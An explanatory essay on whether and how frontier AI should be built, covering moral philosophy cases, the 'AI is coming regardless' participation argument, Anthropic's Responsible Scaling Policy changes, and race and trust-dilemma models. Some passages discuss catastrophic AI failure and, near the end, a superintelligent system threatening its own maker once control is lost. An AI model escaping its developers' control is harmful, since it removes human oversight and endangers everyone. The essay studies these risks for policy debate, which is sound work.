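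If training a model is wrong, a company determined to train it has an actual duty to train it carefully and an ideal duty not to train it, and training it carefully satisfies only the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this distinction because "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here and it is unclear which kind of duty is supposed to guide action. It suggests that both are ordinary duties, in force at different times. This fits a training run well, because the duty not to train, if there is one, applies until the company can no longer cancel the run. The company's determination to go ahead is a poor reason to stop discussing that duty.

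### A developer that could build safely but won't

So far we have assumed that a company can simply choose to build carefully. In practice it chooses to start, and has to take care later, perhaps under pressure from investors and rivals. Philosophers discuss such choices through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman introduced in 1978 and Jackson and Pargetter (1986) took up in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. In their version, which Chung (2019) retells in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, the professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, and nobody would review the book. That would be the worst outcome, and declining falls between the two.

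The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main answers to whether Procrastinate should accept. Possibilists hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over her life. Procrastinate can accept and write the review, so he ought to accept. Actualists hold that the right choice depends on what would actually happen. If he accepted, there would be no review, so he ought to decline.

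Suppose a company could build frontier AI carefully, which would be worth +5, but if it started, it would cut its safety tests short once a rival announced a release date, which would be worth −10. Not starting is worth 0. These options rank in the same order as the professor's. A possibilist concludes that the company ought to start, since starting is part of the best thing it can do, and an actualist concludes that it ought not to. If careful building is instead worth −2, both conclude that the company ought not to start, because not starting is now the best it can do. Under possibilism, then, the safety a developer could achieve counts in favor of starting only if building safely is better than not building, and possibilism doesn't establish that it is.

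Possibilism also doesn't help a developer that can't build safely because nobody knows how, since it concerns what people could do but won't. It is also unclear what "could" means when the care has to come later. Goldman came to think that an agent can do a later act, in the relevant sense, only if wanting now to do it would lead her to do it. A board may sincerely want a year of testing but know that it will give in after three months, whatever it resolves today. By Goldman's standard, careful building is not yet an option for that board. It might become one if the board found a way to bind itself, such as a contract that let an outside inspector stop the release.

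The main objection to possibilism is that following it can produce the worst outcome. This objection grows stronger as the stakes rise from a missing book review to a catastrophe. Possibilists reply that a conditional duty applies alongside the unconditional one. Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to accept the review and write it, but given that he won't write it, he ought to decline. A possibilist can likewise tell the company that it ought to start and be careful, but that if it won't be careful, it ought not to start. In practice, her advice is therefore closer to the actualist's than the dispute suggests.

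The possibilist is closer still to the actualist on what a regulator should do. Critics of possibilism ask what a friend should advise Professor Procrastinate to do, and the obvious answer is to decline the review. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that answer but denies that it refutes his view. An adviser also ought to do the best she can, and if the professor won't write the review no matter what she says, the best she can do is get him to decline. The same applies to an official deciding whether to license a training run. The company's later conduct is outside her control, so even a possibilist official should refuse the licence when she expects the company to cut corners and the result to be worse than no run at all.

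Actualism has difficulties too. A common complaint is that it lets people off too easily, since the professor's own laziness releases him from a duty to accept. Jackson and Pargetter's version also implies that he ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write, and he can't do both. They reply that he can still do everything he ought, because he has a duty to decline only if he would not write. If he accepted and wrote, he would have no such duty. Their pair of duties also breaks the inheritance rule, which produced Doe's duty to kill. Accepting and writing entails accepting, yet on their view the professor ought to accept and write but ought not to accept.

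Jackson and Pargetter's answer works only if it is definite what Professor Procrastinate would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, considers the case where he is overwhelmingly likely to fail. Even if he beats the odds and writes the review, he was still likely to fail, so he still had a reason to decline. The post concludes that a person can have reasons only for single acts, not for whole sequences of them. On this view, Procrastinate ought to say no, though the result would be good if he wrongly said yes and then wrote the review.

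AI developers face this kind of uncertainty. If the company has a probability p of staying careful once it starts, the expected value of starting is 5p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two thirds. When p is one in ten, it is −8.5. By the blog post's reasoning, a company that started at those odds would have been wrong to start even if it happened to stay careful and the outcome was good, so a good safety record afterwards would not show that starting was justified.

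Jackson and Pargetter also distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse in arguments about AI. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they say that to find out whether someone ought to do a particular thing, we should compare it with what she would do instead, and that to find out what she ought to do at a given time, we should compare all the specific things she could do then. Suppose a company would build carelessly if it didn't build carefully, and that careful building is worth −2, careless building −10 and not building 0. The answer to the first question is that the company ought to build carefully, because −2 is better than −10. The answer to the second is that it ought not to build, because 0 is the highest value open to it.

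On this usage, both the company's supporters, who say it ought to build carefully, and its opponents, who say it ought not to build, would be right. Ralph Wedgwood disagrees with the usage because he thinks a much better available option counts against the bad one however narrowly we frame the question. According to the blog post, this dispute is probably only about the English word "ought", since both sides accept every comparison between the options. If so, a company can't gain anything by insisting on the question that favours it.

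### If building is optional

Perhaps building frontier AI is neither required nor forbidden, but anyone who does it has to do it well. Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) shows that even this modest position has a complication. In Horton's example, two children face a deadly threat, and a bystander can save one, save both, or do nothing. She would lose both arms whether she saved one child or two. Doing nothing seems permissible because that is so much to ask, but saving only one seems wrong because she could save both with no greater sacrifice.

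Suppose that the bystander dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. Horton accepts the principle that we ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. It follows that the bystander ought to save neither child rather than save one. That is hard to believe, since a child would die so that she could avoid acting wrongly.

Horton's solution is that whether the rescuer may do nothing depends on what she is willing to give up. If she is unwilling to lose her arms to save either child, she may do nothing. If she is willing to lose them to save one, she can't use the sacrifice as an excuse for not saving both, so she ought to save both. If she still won't, she ought to do the next best thing and save one.

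Pummer finds two difficulties in this. No one who makes a sacrifice to help others would go beyond the call of duty, because being willing to make it would already have made it a duty. And if two people both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose them would have acted wrongly. Pummer rejects Horton's principle instead. He imagines someone who can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second button to save the same hundred and another child's foot, and who will die in agony after pressing either. Pressing neither is permissible and pressing the first is wrong, so by Horton's principle someone who won't press the second ought to let the hundred die. Pummer thinks the bystander ought to save both children or neither, but may save one if she isn't going to save both.

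To apply this to AI, suppose that careless building is worth +1 rather than −10, that careful building is worth +5, and that either requires a great sacrifice from the developer. On Horton's view, a developer unwilling to make that sacrifice may choose not to build, and one willing to make it ought to build carefully. If a developer is willing to make the sacrifice but won't be careful, Horton's reasoning implies that it ought to build carelessly rather than not at all, whereas Pummer's implies only that it may. If careless building is instead worth −10, not building is the next best option after careful building, and both views imply that a developer who won't be careful ought to stop. Pummer compares such duties to the rule that people who aren't going to say something nice should say nothing.

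The rescue is an imperfect model of AI development. Doing nothing is permissible in the rescue because saving anyone would require the bystander to sacrifice their arms, and a company that expects to make billions makes no comparable sacrifice. If careful building really were worth +5 and required little sacrifice from the developer, a supporter could argue that building is a duty and that abstaining is wrong. Pummer finds it plausible that a bystander who could save both children without any sacrifice ought to do so. Care also usually requires extra sacrifice. When it delays a developer by months, Horton's reason for condemning the half-measure, that doing better would require no further sacrifice, no longer applies. The objection to careless building must then be that it harms other people, whereas the bystander who saves one child in Horton's case harms nobody.

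### Gentle murder and careful driving

"This is the best way to build" does not imply "building is permissible", and no discovery about AI could change that. It does not imply that building is wrong, either. "If you drive, you ought to drive carefully" has the same form as "if you murder, you ought to murder gently", and driving is usually permissible. Opponents who compare AI safety research to gentle murder and supporters who compare it to careful driving are therefore both assuming an answer to whether building is permissible. Similarly, calling the duty to build carefully a "contrary-to-duty obligation" assumes that there is a duty not to build.

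Logic alone can't settle how building compares with not building. According to the participation argument, careful developers should take part because powerful AI is coming regardless. This bases the comparison on a claim about what would happen if they stayed out. Opponents who reject that claim can still demand strict testing from companies that they think should not be building at all. Making that demand doesn't mean they approve of building, just as begging a murderer to be gentle doesn't mean approving of the murder.

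## The argument that powerful AI will be built anyway

In the three-option table, a company that refuses to build leaves the world at 0 only if nobody else builds. Many developers expect that somebody will, and the participation argument starts from that expectation:

1. Powerful AI is coming regardless.
2. A careful developer at the frontier improves the outcome.
3. No moral constraint forbids taking part.
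4. So taking part is justified.

Unlike the step from "build carefully" to "build", this argument compares building with not building, but only for one developer at a time. Someone could accept every premise and still think the world would be better off if nobody built powerful AI, because premise 1 is a prediction, not a recommendation.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI explain their existence

Anthropic states the argument briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on the values it wants its Claude models to have. The company thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, a position it admits is peculiar. It calls this "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Anthropic also concedes that a wiser and more coordinated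 civilisation would probably proceed differently, so it is defending its conduct in a situation it would not have chosen.

Three years earlier, Anthropic had relied more on the needs of research. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a major reason for the company's existence is that safety researchers have to work on frontier models. It gives four grounds for this:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
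- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

These are reasons to study frontier models, which a researcher might do at another company or through access that a government required companies to give. Anthropic answers that the work needs an institution that can handle large models, puts safety first, and can quickly build new safety research into real systems. The four grounds also depend partly on premise 1, because nobody needs to learn how to make a more capable model safe if nobody is going to train one. A supporter who wants superintelligence eventually can reply that people will learn to build it safely only by building up to it in steps.

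Anthropic also planned for the possibility that AI safety is unsolvable, in which case, it wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Its job would then be to collect the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. This gives even someone who leans towards the null option a reason to take part, since evidence from inside a laboratory might persuade governments to stop development. But the warning could come too late because, as Anthropic says, such a world might look like a safe one until very powerful systems exist.

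OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through their litigation, Sam Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's founding announcement that December stressed the value of a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, the company added that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough unless OpenAI also worked at the cutting edge of capabilities. The charter also says that if a careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

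Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Much the same reasoning supported this as had helped create OpenAI six years earlier, when there was a wish for an alternative to Google.

### Regardless of what?

Premise 1 can mean that powerful AI will arrive whatever one company does, or that it will arrive whatever anyone does. A single company needs only the first claim to make the argument, and that claim is much easier to believe. But it doesn't help a government that is deciding whether to permit frontier training, or governments that are negotiating a halt, because they could change what all the companies do.

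The weaker claim can also be true because of the people who rely on it. Suppose only five companies can build powerful AI. Each sees the other four building it, concludes that abstaining would change nothing, and joins in. Each company is right that the others will build powerful AI even if it abstains, but nobody would build it if all five abstained.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, doesn't think a company in this position should act on the policy it would like all the companies to follow, because some developers' beliefs and intentions suggest they would keep developing powerful AI even if everyone else agreed to stop. If one of the five is like that, the other four can't prevent powerful AI by abstaining, though they might slow it down. His argument also depends on facts about particular rivals, which could change if a government made further development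 illegal.

Anthropic's 2023 case for expecting rapid AI progress is partly a forecast of what companies like it would choose to do. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, models had improved predictably as developers used more of it, and training one still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope. Some of the forecasters had contributed to this progress. Anthropic notes that several members of its founding team developed the "scaling laws" that describe the improvement, and that the team then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Anthropic would have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but thinks it has to prepare for the outcomes it expects rather than the ones it hopes for. That is sensible for someone who can only prepare, but a company that trains frontier models also affects which outcome occurs.

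### When joining lowers the risk

Premises 1 and 2 can be combined into a condition that a company could try to check. Let R(others) be the risk of catastrophe if the company stays out and others build, and R(join) the risk if it joins. Let q be the chance that its staying out leads to nobody building. If the company stays out, there is a probability of 1 − q that others build, and the formula counts the remaining cases as free of risk. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

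R(join) < (1 − q) × R(others).

Suppose, using invented figures, that R(others) is 20% and that a careful newcomer would lower the risk to 16%. Joining then reduces the risk only if q is below 20%. Staying out leaves a risk of 18% if q is 10% and 14% if q is 30%, compared with 16% from joining.

The threshold for q equals the proportion by which joining would cut the risk. Cutting four points from a 20% risk reduces it by a fifth, so q must be below a fifth. A company that could halve the risk could join if q were below 50%, while one that could cut it by a twentieth would need q to be below 5%. The argument therefore works best for a developer that would greatly reduce the risk and whose absence would not deter its rivals.

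One company among several well-funded rivals probably has a low q, which is why the participation argument is hard to dismiss. A company deciding whether to be the first in a new field may have a much higher q. So may a government that can bind every developer in its territory, especially if few other countries could continue without those developers. The argument is therefore weaker for decision-makers with more power over whether AI gets built.

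The formula leaves out the dangers a world would still face if it didn't build more capable AI, including pandemics, wars and the AI it already has. If those dangers add up to a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the 16% and 20% already include them, joining helps as long as q is below about 27%. The formula also assumes that staying out either stops everyone or has no effect. Suppose instead that a company's absence would delay its rivals by a year, and that safety researchers would use the year to cut R(others) from 20% to 17%. Joining at 16% would then help only if q were below about 6%.

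The argument also leaves out the benefits of powerful AI. If powerful AI is coming regardless, its cures and wealth are coming too. A company that relies on premise 1 can therefore take credit only for benefits that would otherwise arrive later or not at all. It can't excuse the risks by saying that others would have imposed them and then claim credit for all the benefits.

### How joining can raise the risk

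R(join) has to include the company's effect on its rivals. A new competitor may attract investment to the field, train staff who later leave for other firms, or release a product that others hurry to match. Suppose the company's safety work lowers the original 20% by four points, but the extra competition raises it by three. R(join) is then 19%, and joining helps only if q is below 5%. If competition raises it by five points instead, R(join) is 21%, and joining makes things worse even if AI is inevitable.

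Anthropic recognised the danger in 2023. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and it had held back the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, until its lead over the best public systems had narrowed. Such restraint conflicts with the company's need for income, because selling leading models pushes rivals to catch up. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes commercial success as central to the company's mission because it pays for frontier research and brings more influence over policy and industry norms.

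In *Anthropic*, a set of personal notes, Matuschak complains that the 2023 document does not discuss incentives. He thinks founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a long defence is needed for the claim that they would resist it. He also asks why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

The company has since offered some evidence on that last point. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 safety policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required frontier developers to publish such documents. Anthropic is assessing its own influence here, and a published framework does not show how far risk has fallen. But premise 2 requires this kind of influence, and a developer far behind the frontier might not have had it.

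This kind of influence creates a difficulty for premise 1. A participant has to claim that it can change how powerful AI is built but not whether or when. Both claims could be true, since a company might persuade its rivals to test their models but fail to persuade them to stop. Still, a company influential enough to change an industry's habits probably has some effect on how fast the industry moves, and it should not set q at zero without an argument.

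### Taking part without an adequate plan

Carlsmith accepted his job at Anthropic, where he helps design Claude's constitution, while believing that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks the technology such companies are developing has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. The most promising plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems rapidly solve the problem of controlling more capable ones, while companies and states compete. He became more pessimistic after spending much of a year working out that plan in detail.

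He also denies that cures and economic growth currently justify the risk. He thinks even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research. The only justification he finds viable for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else might otherwise develop it. He adds that some versions of that justification are bad, such as simply wanting to take part.

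Carlsmith rejects the direct case for building but accepts a form of the participation argument. He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He prefers the field with the company in it, but he points out that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Many of them might be doing safety research at universities, charities or government institutes, and the company may have gathered too many such people in one place.

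On Carlsmith's view, if rivals are the only good reason to build, a developer should want an agreement that binds them and should be ready to stop once it exists. He supports a well-designed global restraint on superintelligence and thinks Anthropic should too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for developers to coordinate on the pace of AI progress. Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic may at some point need to drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any argument for the company that relies on it accepting crippling commercial losses, and he acknowledges that employees who hold its shares have a financial reason to carry on.

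### If I don't do it, someone else will

Premise 3 is about whether a good effect on the outcome is enough to justify building frontier AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a set of related excuses, including that of a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons because someone else would take the job if he refused.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits rob a hundred villagers, who each have a bowl of a hundred beans. One week each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a share in a harm counts even when it is too small for anyone to notice. So a company that brings powerful AI forward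 by a week cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody would notice a week's difference.

It is a different excuse to say that someone else would have done the same thing. If another bandit would have taken the same bean, refusing to take it leaves the villager no better fed. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal, so George would slow the research by taking it. Williams objected to a morality that treats this calculation as obviously decisive and gives no special weight to the fact that George himself would be making the weapons, though he did not claim that the calculation was mistaken.

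A careful AI developer resembles George, except that George fills a post somebody else would have filled, while a new AI company usually increases the number of laboratories. Its rivals keep their staff and computers, so the company can improve the outcome only by influencing them or getting ahead of them.

If building frontier AI is wrong, a company that trains its own model is more than complicit, because it is doing the wrong itself. Complicity better describes an employee, who contributes to a project that other people direct. Carlsmith starts by assuming that someone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. He thinks a particular job can be an exception, and that safety research often is. Even then, he treats whether taking the job is permissible as a separate question, and answers it by appealing to intuitions about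 people he knows.

A strict opponent would deny premise 3. Suppose a killer is about to murder John Doe's mother brutally, and Doe can prevent it only by killing her gently himself. She would suffer less, but many people would still call it murder and think it wrong. On their view, a duty not to impose a deadly risk on others does not lapse because someone else is ready to impose a larger one. Defenders of participation can answer that Doe's mother might beg him to do it, and that people threatened by a careless developer might likewise want a careful one to build powerful AI first. So far, developers have mostly assumed that people want this.

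### Whether safety work can raise the eventual harm

Premise 2 takes it for granted that safety work makes the outcome safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, construct an argument that it may do the opposite. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would not prevent the fall, but it would let her climb higher first, so a kind bystander should refuse. The version for AI has four premises:

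1. A safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more, will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an act to make things worse, you should not do it.

It follows that nobody should provide safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to an implausible conclusion, and they ask readers which premise is false.

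Some safety work also seems to hasten the danger it is meant to reduce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models better behaved but also easier to sell. Anthropic reports that people in AI safety often debate whether the method "really" was safety research. It thinks the method was, because later safety methods build on it. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which may bring disaster sooner.

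The argument depends heavily on how certain failure is. Suppose that without safety measures, failure is certain and causes 100 units of harm, and that with them, any failure would cause 200. If the measures have a 60% chance of preventing failure, the expected harm falls to 80, so they are worth having. If they have only a 10% chance, it rises to 180, and they do more harm than good. Safety work reduces expected harm only if it cuts the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage.

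Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can keep preventing disaster as AI grows more powerful. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety becomes ever harder to achieve, while a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. Even if the power to protect grew as fast as the power to harm, protection would sometimes fall short, with worse results each time. These are good reasons to expect an eventual failure if AI keeps gaining power without limit, but weaker reasons to expect one within any particular period, and developers could stop making AI more powerful when that period ends.

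The focus on the first failure is also questionable, as an example from Cappelen and colleagues shows. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack far deadlier, yet you should obviously save it, because the town and the city are lost either way. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is more complicated, since an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. Preventing small accidents could then remove a chance to avoid a later disaster, but only if such accidents really do lead people to stop or change course. If they don't, letting them happen achieves nothing.

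Unlike chalk, handles fixed to the cliff would give the climber something to grab as she fell, as well as making the climb easier. Cappelen and colleagues accept that providing them could be a great idea. A way to shut down a misbehaving model might be a handle, whereas a technique that only makes the model more pleasant to use is closer to chalk. A careful developer that wants credit under premise 2 should be able to point to some measures of the first kind.

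The climber could also come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention, as a reply for others to explore, that people might choose not to develop very powerful AI, and they list a ban on some kinds of research among the policies their argument might support. If the climber is certain to fall only if she keeps climbing, advising her to stop is better than withholding her chalk. The puzzle and the participation argument both rest on the assumption that AI development will continue.

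### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company that takes part because others would build anyway has to decide how far to go along with them. Anthropic has given two different answers in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing the largest risks from its models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling (any broad increase in its models' capability), or delay releasing models, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In a footnote about how to classify models, it added that the catastrophic risk posed by other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose such a risk.

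This was a promise of temporary, unilateral abstention tied to a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until early 2026, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic changed its approach in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their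 ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The last row of the table describes the case that the two promises of delay do not cover, and it is not in the policy.

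| Anthropic's position | Promise to delay |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
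| It is not clearly ahead, and some competitor is careless or hard to assess | None |

The participation argument describes the empty case, in which careless rivals are close behind or ahead. Even the promise in the first row lasts only as long as the company's lead. A company six months ahead could spend about six months on extra safety work before the promise ran out, however much more work remained.

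In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if its policy does not require it. Employees, rivals and governments could hold the company to a promise to pause under stated conditions, but a pause at its discretion depends on what its leaders decide at the time, when stopping might mean giving up a great deal of money.

Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act, and governments had moved slowly. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, and cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,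 an executive defends the decision, arguing that unilateral commitments make little sense if competitors are "blazing ahead".

Critics saw a larger retreat. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion, argued that the earlier text had clearly read as an unconditional policy, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies. Anthropic already knew about its competitors in 2023, when it wrote the footnote refusing to use their models as an excuse.

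Under version 3.0, the company can use that excuse if it does so openly. Suppose Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because other companies' systems would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then explain in a risk report how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report in addition to the chief executive. This procedure makes the participation argument easier for outsiders to check, though the company can redact the public version of the report and still makes the final decision.

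Whether the change was wise depends largely on q. If Anthropic's rivals would have carried on regardless of a lone pause, the old promise would have done little except remove a careful developer from the frontier. But the promise could also have forced a reluctant Anthropic to stop, which would have been valuable if a leading company's decision to stop would alarm governments into acting. No company has stopped permanently for these reasons, so neither side has a precedent to cite.

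Unlike unilateral promises, promises that depend on other companies reassure a rival that it will not lose its place by being careful. But if every developer adopted the promises in the table, and none was clearly ahead or had yet shown that its models were safe, no promise would require anyone to delay. One developer would have to delay first, or somebody outside the industry would have to make them all delay together. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed every relevant frontier developer and decided whether each one's case for safety was good enough.

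## Whether frontier AI could be left unbuilt

If powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone does, the null option isn't available, and nobody can fairly fault developers for not choosing it. That would leave only the two ways of building in the three-option table to compare. So much depends on what people mean when they say that nothing can stop AI.

The participation argument requires only the weaker claim that one company can't stop the others. Leaving frontier AI unbuilt is impossible only if all the developers and governments together couldn't stop. People who say it is impossible often just mean that developers and governments won't stop, which is a prediction about what they will choose.

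Suppose a car has rolled onto a pedestrian, and five bystanders could lift it together, but none could lift it alone. Four stand and watch. The fifth has no duty to lift the car, because she can't, but she should shout at the others to help and lift with them if they come. The four can't excuse themselves by saying the car was never going to move, because it didn't move as a result of their failure to help.

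A company whose rivals refuse to stop is in the fifth bystander's position. It can't stop more capable AI from being built, so it has no duty to do so. It can still end its own training runs, and it can sign an agreement if its rivals offer one. If the rivals and their governments could stop but won't, that affects what everyone else should do, just as Professor Procrastinate's laziness affects what his friend should advise. Their unwillingness doesn't release them from any duty of their own.

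Some things are possible only by doing terrible harm, such as ending AI research by destroying most of the world's computers. Enough harm can excuse people for not stopping, just as impossibility can, but that excuse depends on comparing what stopping would sacrifice with what it would save, a comparison people skip when they call stopping impossible.

### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

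In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes the idea of inevitability precise with his technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

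He accepts that funding affects which capabilities come first. But he thinks the neglected ones will come too, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could one day let a university do a training run that now requires a giant company. A ban that covered only the largest runs would then have to become stricter over time.

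The proviso about development efforts covers science and technology as a whole, so the conjecture wouldn't apply if people stopped all research. If they stopped only AI research, it would still imply that they eventually get superintelligence, provided that superintelligence is possible and counts as an important basic capability. It gives no date, so it is compatible with a thirty-year halt. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Someone who accepted the conjecture could therefore still want safety research to come before superintelligence.

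Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop something they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Opponents of such a ban therefore can't use the conjecture to prove that the ban must fail, because they would have to assume that the conjecture has no exceptions, which is what the ban's supporters dispute.

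### A race that somebody always wins

A second source of pessimism is competition. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they published in a journal in 2016, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
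- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

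Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

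s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

With full enmity and μ = 1, where a higher μ means skill matters more, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because teams then gain less by skipping precautions.

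Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the situation is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is one half in that case. It rises to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and is also two thirds if everyone's capability is public. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks that it wouldn't otherwise take. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

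No team in this model can decline to build. A team that takes every safety precaution still produces a working AI, only more slowly. The model shows how a race between committed builders can become dangerous, but it assumes that they race, so it can't show that they had to. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that teams could depart from the result of pure competition by building trust, merging and making agreements.

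### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A model can only test whether rivals could agree not to race if holding back is one of their options. The tables below include that option for two states in the same position. The figures are the payoffs to one state, whose choices are listed on the left.

In a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 1 |

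In a stag hunt:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The tables differ in one number. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although each would get 10 if neither raced. In the stag hunt, a state does better by racing only if its rival races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, so only distrust would lead either to hunt a hare instead.

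In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the contest for superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma (the second table uses their figures). They adopt two assumptions made by people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put survival first. On those assumptions, a rival that saw itself losing would have reason to attack the leader's data centres with cyberweapons or missiles before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own maker if the maker lost control of it. Whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could end democracy in the country that won. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody raced.

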